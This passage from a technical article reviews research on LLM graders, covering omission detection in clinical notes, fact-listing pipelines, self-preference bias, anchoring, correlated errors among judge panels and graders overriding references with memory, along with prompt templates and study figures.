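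The eight graders differed in three ways: whether they checked only that the transcript supports the note or also that the note is complete, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether they used one call or combined eight. They all used the same OpenAI GPT model, with no reasoning and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer.

Paired discrimination is the share of pairs in which the grader scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. In practice there is no clean copy to compare with, so the last two columns show how often each grader flagged single notes. The results cover the 495 pairs in the evaluation set.

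| What the grader checks | Output | Calls | Pairs with added or altered content | Pairs with omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
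| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every grader recognised added or altered content well (0.79 to 0.94) but omissions poorly (0.50 to 0.63). None of them was usable on single notes. The two that caught the most omissions also flagged almost a third of the clean notes.

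With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, two of the designs again scored higher on added or altered content (0.95 and 0.96) than on omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But Gemini's completeness score flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and 2.1% of the clean ones, so the poor results on single notes don't hold for every model. Gemini also used a little reasoning, which may explain some of the difference.

People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages and caught a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or false statements. That was a different task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

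### Why rewording and voting did not help

Most of the usual remedies changed how many notes the grader flagged without making it better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. Adding completeness to the single yes/no question raised detection from 9.6% to 40.3%, but it also raised false alarms from 8.9% to 31.8%. Asking for a score instead lowered both rates. Combining eight calls improved paired discrimination on omissions by 0.036 on average. Voting can reduce random variation between calls, but it doesn't help when the model overlooks the same fact every time.

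Composo's own production grader had an instruction that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting this line lowered detection of omissions from 16.4% to 13.1%, but adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% in all three versions. Even with the added instruction, the grader's paired discrimination on omissions was only 0.556.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One prompt improved paired discrimination by 0.052 on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 0.023 below the original prompt on 47 new ones. Another gained 0.004 on the new consultations. An earlier run had produced a prompt with an instruction to list the transcript's facts before checking the note. That prompt also seemed to fail, but the grader ran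 without reasoning and had too few tokens to follow the instruction.

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, found a similar pattern in answers to patients' questions. They measured AUC, the probability that a grader scores a random complete answer above a random incomplete one, which is 0.5 by chance. It ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across three models and several prompts. On the HealthBench dataset, adding examples and more detailed instructions to one of GPT-5 Mini's prompts raised its F1 from 0.54 to 0.67 but lowered its AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. The same change raised Llama 3.3 70B's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63, so a shift in threshold does not explain all the gains. These graders had no evidence bundle and had to rely on their own knowledge of what a good answer would include.

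### Listing the facts before reading the answer

The remedy is to replace the open question "is anything missing?" with a separate check for each fact. Adapted from medical notes to answers based on retrieved passages, the procedure is:

1. Give a model the question and the evidence, but not the answer, and have it list the facts that the answer should contain.
2. Remove duplicates and unsupported facts from the list, and grade the importance of the rest.
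3. Check whether the answer contains each fact, with a separate verdict for each one.
4. Search the answer again for every fact marked absent.
5. Label the required facts that are still absent as FNs, and report them by name.

The model must not see the answer in step 1, because the answer could influence which facts it considers important. A prompt for this step could read:

```
List the facts in the evidence that an answer to the question
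should contain.

1. Write one fact per record, with its names, numbers and dates.
2. Include every fact that the question asks for. Include other facts
   only if leaving them out would mislead the reader.
3. Leave out points on which the evidence is unclear or contradictory.
4. Give the sentence number and copy the words that establish the fact.
5. Grade the importance of each fact, using the rubric below.

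QUESTION
{question}

EVIDENCE
{numbered evidence}

RUBRIC
{importance rubric}
```

A separate call then checks the list:

```
For each fact, decide whether the answer contains it.

- PRESENT: the answer states the fact, in any wording and in any place.
  Copy the words that state it.
- ABSENT: the answer does not state the fact, or gets part of it wrong.

Return one record per fact. Do not give an overall verdict.

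FACTS
{list of facts}

ANSWER
{answer}
```

In the Marie Curie example, the grader should mark the 1911 chemistry prize ABSENT because the answer gives the wrong year. An ABSENT verdict, like NOT_IN_EVIDENCE, has no quotation for code to check, so step 4 is a second check.

Giving a separate verdict on each fact helps a grader detect omissions more than simply having a list of facts. In a test by Fox and colleagues on 151 pairs, a grader that gave one overall score had a paired discrimination on omissions of 0.570, which rose to 0.634 when the prompt included a list of facts. A grader that gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list reached 0.786. Extra reasoning explains only part of the improvement, since allowing the overall grader to reason raised its result to 0.670, or 0.699 with the list.

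### Two versions and what they cost

Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this approach, a pipeline and a single prompt. The pipeline extracts, audits and checks the facts in separate calls, and flags a note if any critical fact is absent. The single prompt comes from the earlier GEPA run, but the model now has enough room to reason. It lists and checks the facts in one call and returns a score, and the researchers flag any note that scores below 10 in at least two of three runs.

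| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with omissions flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with critical omissions flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The single prompt finds more omissions for about a tenth of the price, but someone has to reread the note to see what is missing. The pipeline's cost falls to $0.14 when several notes share the same list of facts, and a system that grades many answers to one question could save money in the same way. The two versions caught partly different notes, so using both might help, but the researchers did not test the combination on single notes.

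The pipeline is worse at finding added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any required facts. Its paired discrimination on these pairs was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single prompt. The pipeline therefore needs a separate check of the answer's claims.

The pipeline may also have an unfair advantage, because the researchers built the benchmark by listing facts in much the same way. Two results count against this. A simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well on the same pairs. Fox, a physician who had designed the study and so was not an independent judge, also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best overall grader disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time without knowing which verdict came from which.

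Results on real notes were less favourable. The researchers applied both versions to 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had omissions that a panel of models had verified. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of these 87 and 22.4% of the notes in which the panel had found no errors. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be omissions that the panel missed. With a new threshold chosen on the real notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. A threshold that works on artificial errors should therefore be reset on real answers before use.

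### Facts that survive elsewhere in the answer

Both versions fail when a fact is missing from its main place in a note but still appears elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the pipeline flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind in the full benchmark, the remaining statement was under a different heading. For example, a finding might be missing from the examination section but still appear in the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

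Whether this is an error depends on how people use the text. Under the definition of an FN used here, an answer that states the fact anywhere has not omitted it, so a grader would be right to accept it. But a clinician may read only the section of a medical note where the fact should be, and so miss it. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, which would treat the fact as misplaced, but they have not tested this.

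### Deciding which facts the answer needed

Even a perfect search for missing facts would be of little use if the list of required facts were wrong. The simpler fact-listing method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, because no normal note includes everything. The researchers' own extraction method also listed too many facts, with an average of 42.4 for consultations written for the study, compared with 24.1 in lists written by people. They then kept only facts whose absence would make a competent clinician consider the note deficient, which reduced the averages to between 24.8 and 32.6, depending on the source of the consultations.

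Importance is hard to judge consistently without written criteria. Two models that graded the same 171 details had a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With a written rubric, two models reached 0.662 on 683 details. The models and the details both differed between the two tests, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement. It asks the following questions in order:

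1. Would the error plausibly lead a clinician to act differently? If so, the fact is critical.
2. Would it remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk? If so, the fact is critical.
3. Would it materially weaken the note as a record? If so, the fact is supporting.
4. If none of these applies, the fact is peripheral.

When it is unclear which of two grades applies, the grader assigns the lower one. For question answering, the rubric needs an extra rule that any fact the question directly asks for is required. For example, the year of Marie Curie's birth doesn't affect anyone's safety, but an answer to a question about when she was born is incomplete without it.

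Agreement between models doesn't show that the grades are right. A clinician who was not involved in the study applied the rubric to 12 errors found in real notes, matching the existing grade for nine and differing by one grade for three. But when Fox reviewed ten facts the pipeline had treated as critical, he rated only one of them critical at first, and six after seeing more context. He considered all ten clinically material. Changing the cut-off to also flag notes with missing supporting facts raised the pipeline's detection to 59.0%, but 35.7% of the clean notes were then flagged too.

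Two graders can also agree that an answer is incomplete but give different reasons. In one of DeLucia and colleagues' examples, the clinician's reason was that the answer did not warn against weights that could fall on the patient's abdomen, while the model's was that it lacked warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When a model and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases. A test of omission detection should therefore compare the missing facts each grader lists as well as their verdicts.

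### Recall as a score

Recall is useful for comparing systems over many answers, but a single omission barely changes it when the list of required facts is long. In Fox and colleagues' test, clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. Flagging notes by a recall threshold caught 7.6% of those with omissions, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Flagging every note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts. A report should therefore list the missing critical facts alongside recall.

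### Evidence from outside medical notes

Only limited evidence supports listing the required facts for general questions. Doing so helped in Zhang's experiment on ambiguous questions, but not on the items Zhang labelled by hand.

Chen and colleagues tested whether models could find errors in answer keys, which list all the acceptable answers to a question. They removed two correct words from some keys and added two wrong ones to others. On keys of synonyms, Qwen 2.5 14B caught 86% of the added words and 15% of the missing ones. Qwen 2.5 72B caught 37.5% of the missing words, but it proposed an average of 5.46 unnecessary additions to each complete key.

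GPT-5.1 had the same difficulty on a simpler task in which it could see all 15 candidate words and the rule for choosing them. It found 94.3% of the added words and 63.6% of the missing ones. But it also proposed additions to 54.4% of the complete keys, so the 63.6% may largely reflect a tendency to add words.

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result for mental-health chatbots. On the paper's own dataset, GPT-4o-mini's F1 was about 0.59 for omissions and 0.17 for hallucinations, but its accuracy was almost the same, at 54.7% and 54.6%. It found 66.7% of the omissions, and its precision of 53.8% implies that it also flagged more than half of the complete replies. Its F1 was higher for omissions because it flagged more replies, not because it was better at telling faulty replies from sound ones.

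Hussain and colleagues did find omissions easier to detect than hallucinations on a public dataset. GPT-4o-mini found 48.9% of the omissions, with an implied false-alarm rate of about 18%, but only 1.6% of the hallucinations. The graders had no passages to check against, which makes invented statements harder to recognise. Some omissions in this field are also easy to anticipate, such as a reply to someone with thoughts of self-harm that doesn't mention a crisis line. A grader that expects such items may, in effect, be checking the answer against a short list of required facts, though Hussain and colleagues did not test this explanation.

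## Deciding whether a model should grade its own answer

Self-grading can go wrong in three ways:

- **Anchoring:** the wrong answer already stands in the conversation, and the model repeats it despite the evidence.
- **Self-preference:** the model overrates its own text, even in a new conversation.
- **Shared error:** the gap in knowledge that caused the mistake also hides it from the model.

Starting a new conversation removes the earlier answer from the model's context, and using a different model means the grader didn't write the answer. Neither change helps if the grader has the same gap as the original model.

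### Anchoring on an earlier answer

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) measured how strongly an earlier wrong answer keeps a model from giving the right one when its sources contain it. Four open-weight models first answered hard research questions without any sources, and the researchers kept the wrong answers. Each model then received the question again with up to 3,000 words of passages that contained the right answer. In one condition, the conversation already included the model's own wrong answer, stated as "The answer is ...". In another, a user claimed to be certain of that wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The study covered 709 questions, and a model saw the same passages in every condition.

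| Model | Change in accuracy with its own confident answer in view | Change when a user insisted |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss 120B | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |

Anchoring was therefore a serious problem for Nemotron and a small one for the other three models. Nemotron also used the passages least well when no earlier answer was in view, answering 73.2% of the questions correctly while the others all exceeded 90%. Depending on the wording of the earlier turn, it repeated the wrong answer in 7.5% of its responses (a hedged guess), 27.5% (a confident answer) or 49.1% (the user insisting).

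gpt-oss lost accuracy in a different way. Under insistence it repeated the wrong answer in only 4.7% of its responses, but the share in which it declined to answer rose from 0.4% to 8.3%. The insisting condition changed the speaker, the wording and the request all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them did the damage. It is still a good reason not to write a grading prompt that says "please confirm that this answer is correct".

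The earlier answer had more influence when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. Gemma declined to answer 383 such questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer, but it answered 160 of them wrongly when the conversation contained its own confident wrong answer, which it repeated. The equivalent grading mistake would be marking a claim SUPPORTED when the bundle doesn't settle it. The earlier answer had less influence when the passages were short and decisive. In a smaller test with such passages, only one of 312 responses repeated the wrong answer, although about half of the responses had no earlier guess in view and the guess was always hedged.

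All of this concerns answering a question again, whereas a grader labels claims. A grader must see the answer to check it, so a new conversation can't remove the answer, only present it as a text to examine instead of something the model has said. Pagadala and colleagues didn't test that change. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Across ten models, the same output often got a more favourable rating when it appeared in the model's own turn than in an ordinary prompt.

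### Preference for one's own output

Most studies of self-preference show a model two answers to a question, one of them its own, and ask which is better. A model that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. To separate these cases, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks, whose answers a program can check, in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Eleven models from 2024 compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders.

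Much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer over another model's and only one of the two was correct, its own was correct about 97% of the time in mathematics and 84% on factual questions. Models that answered more accurately also tended to judge more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. But Qwen's percentages were high partly because most of the models it was compared with were weaker. When it chose its own factual answer over GPT-4o's, it was right only 45% of the time.

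A model's preference for its own answer does harm when that answer is wrong and the other is right. In such cases, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73.5% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models had fewer of these cases, but tended to choose the wrong answer more often when they occurred. This is a problem for self-grading because the grader does worst on the answers that most need checking.

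A judge may favor its own wrong answer because it can't solve the problem, in which case it might choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by reproducing the experiments of four earlier papers, including the one by Chen, Wei and colleagues, with an added control. Wherever a judge's own answer was the worse one, they replaced it with another model's answer that had also lost, and measured how much support the judge gave the replacement. They counted as self-preference only the extra support the judge gave its own answer.

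| Judge | Task | Average probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Factual questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
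| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured exceeded the control. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference was concentrated in larger models, particularly the Qwen2.5 series. Some results are based on few cases; Qwen2.5 72B, for example, had only 20 suitable mathematics problems. The control also assumes that the two losing answers are about equally bad. That is reasonable for mathematics but harder to establish for summaries, where other language models decided which answer was worse.

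This result shows that the models have little favouritism towards their own answers, but they still aren't safe graders of their own work, because they accept another model's wrong answers almost as readily as their own. Hiding which model wrote an answer won't solve this, since the problem is mainly the judge's limited ability to recognise wrong answers.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared only answers of equal quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday requests, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. They then compared how often each model consistently chose its own answer with how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models.

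Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured others' and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of the pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. A grader like Claude Sonnet 4.5 might be too hard on its own answers and so produce false alarms rather than misses. Neither the quality of a model's answers nor its skill at telling good answers from bad ones predicted its bias. The method depends on the two scoring models, but their verdicts on which answers were equal agreed with those of three human experts in 79.8% of deliberately difficult cases.

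*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three outside models as the standard and found that Qwen2.5 0.5B overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and Qwen2.5 14B by only 2.1. This is compatible with the results of Chen, Wei and colleagues, although the studies seem to disagree about the effect of model size, because a large model can be fair on average and still overrate the few wrong answers it gives. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examined data behind the claim that models favour text written by AI and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text.

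### Whether evidence reduces self-preference

In nearly all of these experiments, the model chose between two whole answers and had no source to consult. Labelling claims against retrieved evidence depends less on taste, so the bias should be smaller. The available results support this only indirectly.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) gave judges the correct answer along with the one to grade, and found little self-preference. It counted a case of self-preference only if the model accepted its own answer and nearly all the other judges rejected it, so it would have missed errors that several judges shared. *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) reported that models' bias as evaluators didn't carry over to answering from retrieved passages.

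*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to claim labelling, because its judges checked answers against a list of criteria. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, Gemma 4B still overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong preference for themselves. Bias was comparatively low on the criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. Breaking the judgement into items is evidently not enough, and the items also have to be checkable.

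To test directly whether retrieved passages reduce self-preference, the same model could label claims from its own answers and from others' answers, with and without the passages. Until someone runs this test, it is reasonable to expect that the passages reduce self-preference most for claims they plainly settle, and least for those that require judgement, such as whether a passage "clearly implies" something or whether an omitted fact was important.

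### Shared errors

Repeating a check, like voting on omissions, helps little if every attempt misses the same thing. Take 1,000 claims, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong, and a checker that accepts every right claim and misses 30% of the wrong ones. The number of wrong claims that survive could develop in two ways:

| Checks that a claim has to pass | Wrong claims left if each check misses at random | Wrong claims left if every check misses the same ones |
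|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 18 | 60 |
| 3 | About 5 | 60 |

If three checks miss errors independently, 99.3% of the claims that pass all three are right. If every check misses the same errors, the figure stays at 93.0%, where it was after one check. In that case, someone who assumed the three approvals were independent would be much too confident.

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, states the argument in terms of information. Let G be the answer, T whether it is right, and A₁ to Aₖ the decisions of k checks to accept or reject it. Z is the blind spot, a hidden variable that describes where this kind of model goes wrong. The central assumption is that for anyone who already knows G and Z, the decisions contain no further information about T. It follows that

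```
I(T; A₁, ..., Aₖ | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)
```

The left side is the information that all the decisions together give about correctness to someone who has seen the answer, and the right side is the information that the blind spot gives. The limit holds because, by the assumption, the decisions and Z together give exactly as much information as Z alone, and the decisions without Z can't give more than that. The limit doesn't depend on k, so it is the same for a hundred checks as for one.

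If a checker accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01. In the example above, the checker accepts 30% of wrong claims, so its first approval multiplies the odds by 3.3, from 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. A self-check that misses some of the errors the model made in its answer can therefore still be worth running once.

The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption, as Brilliant acknowledges. One can always define Z after the fact so that the assumption holds, but then the ceiling may be high and the result uninformative. Learning anything about a real system requires specifying the blind spot in advance and measuring it. The assumption fails if the checker can learn something from its input that the blind spot doesn't cover, for example by running a program or retrieving a source.

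That exception matters a great deal here, because a model that hasn't learned when Marie Curie won the chemistry prize can't catch a wrong year from memory, however many times it checks. With the right passage in the bundle, it only has to compare the 1921 in the answer with the 1911 in the passage. This fits the large gains that Kumar and colleagues measured when graders could see the source. The bundle can't prevent the model from misreading the evidence in the same way when it answers and when it grades. If a model treats "fiscal 2025" in a company report as the calendar year, it may write a wrong claim and then approve it for the same reason.

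Some evidence suggests that such overlaps are common even between different models. Brilliant cites a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors overlapped more between models from the same provider and between more capable models.

### A health answer checked by its author

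In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt*, Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn (2026) compared self-grading with a manual check. They wrote a message from a 23-year-old woman who takes isotretinoin, an acne drug that can harm an unborn child, and thinks she might be pregnant. GPT-4o answered the message in September 2024, and they then asked it to judge whether its answer was true and to look for contradictions. Three pharmacists independently checked the same answer against medical sources.

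GPT-4o identified 13 claims in its answer and labelled them all true in 42 seconds. The pharmacists took 18 minutes on average and identified 16 claims, labelling 13 true and three "mostly true". One objection was that the answer understated the importance of folic acid. A more serious one was that the answer advised early on to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test, but its conclusion advised stopping immediately, which the pharmacists considered correct. When GPT-4o checked the answer for contradictions, it missed this one and suggested four unrelated improvements.

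Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model that hadn't written the answer, also found 13 claims and called them all true. GPT-4o agreed with the pharmacists on all 20 statements in a separate medical test, half of them false, and OpenBioLLM disagreed on one. But those statements were clear-cut, such as one about whether a migraine drug treats dizziness, while the faults in the acne answer were in emphasis, timing and consistency.

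This is a single scenario with an old model, and neither model received a set of passages. The case also shows a limit of true-or-false labels, because each piece of advice about isotretinoin might be marked true on its own even though giving both in one answer is dangerous. A passage saying that patients must stop the drug immediately would have given a grader a definite statement to check the advice against.

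### A fresh conversation and hidden authorship

The precaution that uses the fewest extra tokens is to grade in a new conversation that contains the claims and the evidence but not the exchange that produced the answer. Only the evidence has to be sent again. The benefit could be large for a model like Nemotron but might be zero for Qwen3.5. Brilliant also reports Tsui's measurement that 14 models failed, on average, to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output, although they could correct the same errors when a user presented them. Still, the model has the same knowledge and training in a new conversation, and Brilliant recommends starting one only as a rule of thumb that needs testing.

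The prompt should also not indicate who wrote the answer, so it is best to leave out model names and phrases such as "check your answer". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) had ten judges rate texts first without author labels and then with them. All ten rated text labelled as their own higher than text labelled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro raised their ratings for text labelled as their own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its ratings for text labelled as someone else's. Without labels, the judges' overall preference for their own text disappeared once the researchers excluded two judges that were poor at telling good texts from bad.

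A model may still recognise its own style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in a common style, which reduced the self-preference of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points. Splitting an answer into short claims also removes most of its style, so it may reduce self-preference in a similar way without a separate rewriting step.

### Longer reasoning

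Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before the verdict makes judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. They compared verdicts without reasoning, verdicts after a short explanation, and verdicts from related models that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The figures are the share of cases in which the judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one:

| Judge | Task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
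|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Mathematics | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Code | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Factual questions | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Mathematics | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Code | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |

The gains were large for code and smaller for factual questions, where a model can't reason its way to a fact it doesn't know. The models trained for long reasoning judged their own answers rather than the original models' answers, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

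Other results are less encouraging. When Roytburg and colleagues added their control, short reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models. Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation sometimes raised the bias slightly. In tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues, a model trained to reason overrated itself by 4.8 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary model of the same origin.

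These findings conflict less than they appear to, because reasoning can make a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general without changing how it treats its own answers relative to others'. Spotting more wrong answers makes the labels more accurate even if that treatment stays the same.

Yang and colleagues had more success with a structured comparison. Judges chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Much of the average reduction came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Claim-by-claim labelling similarly prevents one appealing feature of an answer from deciding every label.

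### Another model or a panel

A grader from another model family can't be biased towards its own text, and it may have knowledge that the answering model lacks. But a weaker outside grader can easily be worse than self-grading. In the mathematics test by Chen, Wei and colleagues, each grader chose between two answers, one of which was its own. When only one answer was right, Qwen2.5 72B picked it 92.4% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 52.0%, little better than guessing. The researchers advise choosing a grader that is good at the task. The acne example shows that changing model family may also bring no benefit.

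Another option is to let several models vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured what such a panel is worth on a task in which judges label how one text relates to another, with contradiction as one of the labels. With k judges and an average correlation of r between their errors, the effective number of independent judges is

```
k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)
```

The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at that correlation any number of judges is equivalent to at most 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on less than one item. In many of the shared mistakes, the judges wrongly found a contradiction, which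 would be a false alarm in claim grading.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reached a similar result for judges that choose the better of two answers. Its ten open-weight judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Varying the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. Model family made a difference on one dataset, but the ten judges there were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. Treating every vote as independent makes weak evidence look strong. In samples of 100 comparisons, a test that did this found a significant difference 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

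A second grader is therefore useful mainly because its disagreements with the first show which claims need another look. A third or fourth adds less, and the money is probably better spent on having a person check some of the claims on which all the graders agree. In the nine-judge test, the judges were either all right or all wrong on 341 items. They were all wrong on 15% of these, and more voting among the same nine would not have revealed the errors.

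## Checking for outside knowledge and unstable verdicts

A grader that had no part in writing the answer can still label claims from memory, change its labels between runs, or respond to how a claim sounds. Testing for these faults takes fairly little work because nobody has to label real answers by hand. The tests compare the grader's labels with each other or with deliberately planted errors.

### When memory overrides the evidence

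Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether graders follow a reference answer that contradicts what they learned in training. They took questions from four collections and replaced each reference with a wrong one. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, so a reference might say the University of California has 126 campuses instead of 10. Others were plausible, such as saying Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. For each question, the grader graded one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. It was supposed to judge both only by the reference it was given.

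The test covered thirteen models. The six in the table below were more than 91% accurate with the original references. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy fell when the reference changed, on questions people typed into Google and on school science questions.

| Grader | Google questions, random swap | Google questions, plausible swap | Science, random swap | Science, plausible swap |
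|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 30B, trained to reason | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The models erred in both directions. On science questions with random swaps, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the new reference. In claim grading, the wrongly rejected answers would be false alarms. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained to reason accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the new reference, but it also accepted 76% of those that matched the old reference and contradicted the new one, which would be misses in claim grading.

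Two further results suggest that memory is the cause. The loss almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the grader would have given. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to have learned firmly.

Model size made no consistent difference among the Llama and Qwen models, which supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that greater capacity doesn't solve the problem. But GPT-5 hardly had the problem, and training Qwen3 30B to reason removed most of it.

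Prompting helped much less. With random swaps on the Google questions, telling GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference reduced its loss from 37.3 to 22.5 points, and giving it worked examples reduced the loss to 33.3. Asking it to reason first increased the loss to 40.3 points, although with plausible swaps the same request reduced the loss from 13.0 to 8.1. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the model's written reasoning explicitly rejected the reference. In one case, the reasoning stated that Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* should be Shere Khan, regardless of the reference.

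Newer models can still have trouble when a whole passage contradicts what they know. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze established what a model consistently answered without evidence, then gave it passages that agreed or disagreed with that answer. The model had to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2, which they added in a later revision, scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its earlier answer than when the passage agreed, the largest gap among the six models. Conflict hardly affected copying a sentence out of the passage. This gives some reason to make the grader copy the deciding words before it gives a label, though the experiment didn't test that.

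Sun, Bai and Dredze also compared GPT-4o's grading with human grading on 50 answers. The kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between people. In one case, the passage said that most toothaches can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes", and the model's answer repeated the passage. GPT-4o marked the answer incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun, Bai and Dredze suspect that stronger graders may be worse in this respect, but they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a grader, and GPT-5's results in the swapped-reference experiment suggest otherwise.

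### When following the evidence is the mistake

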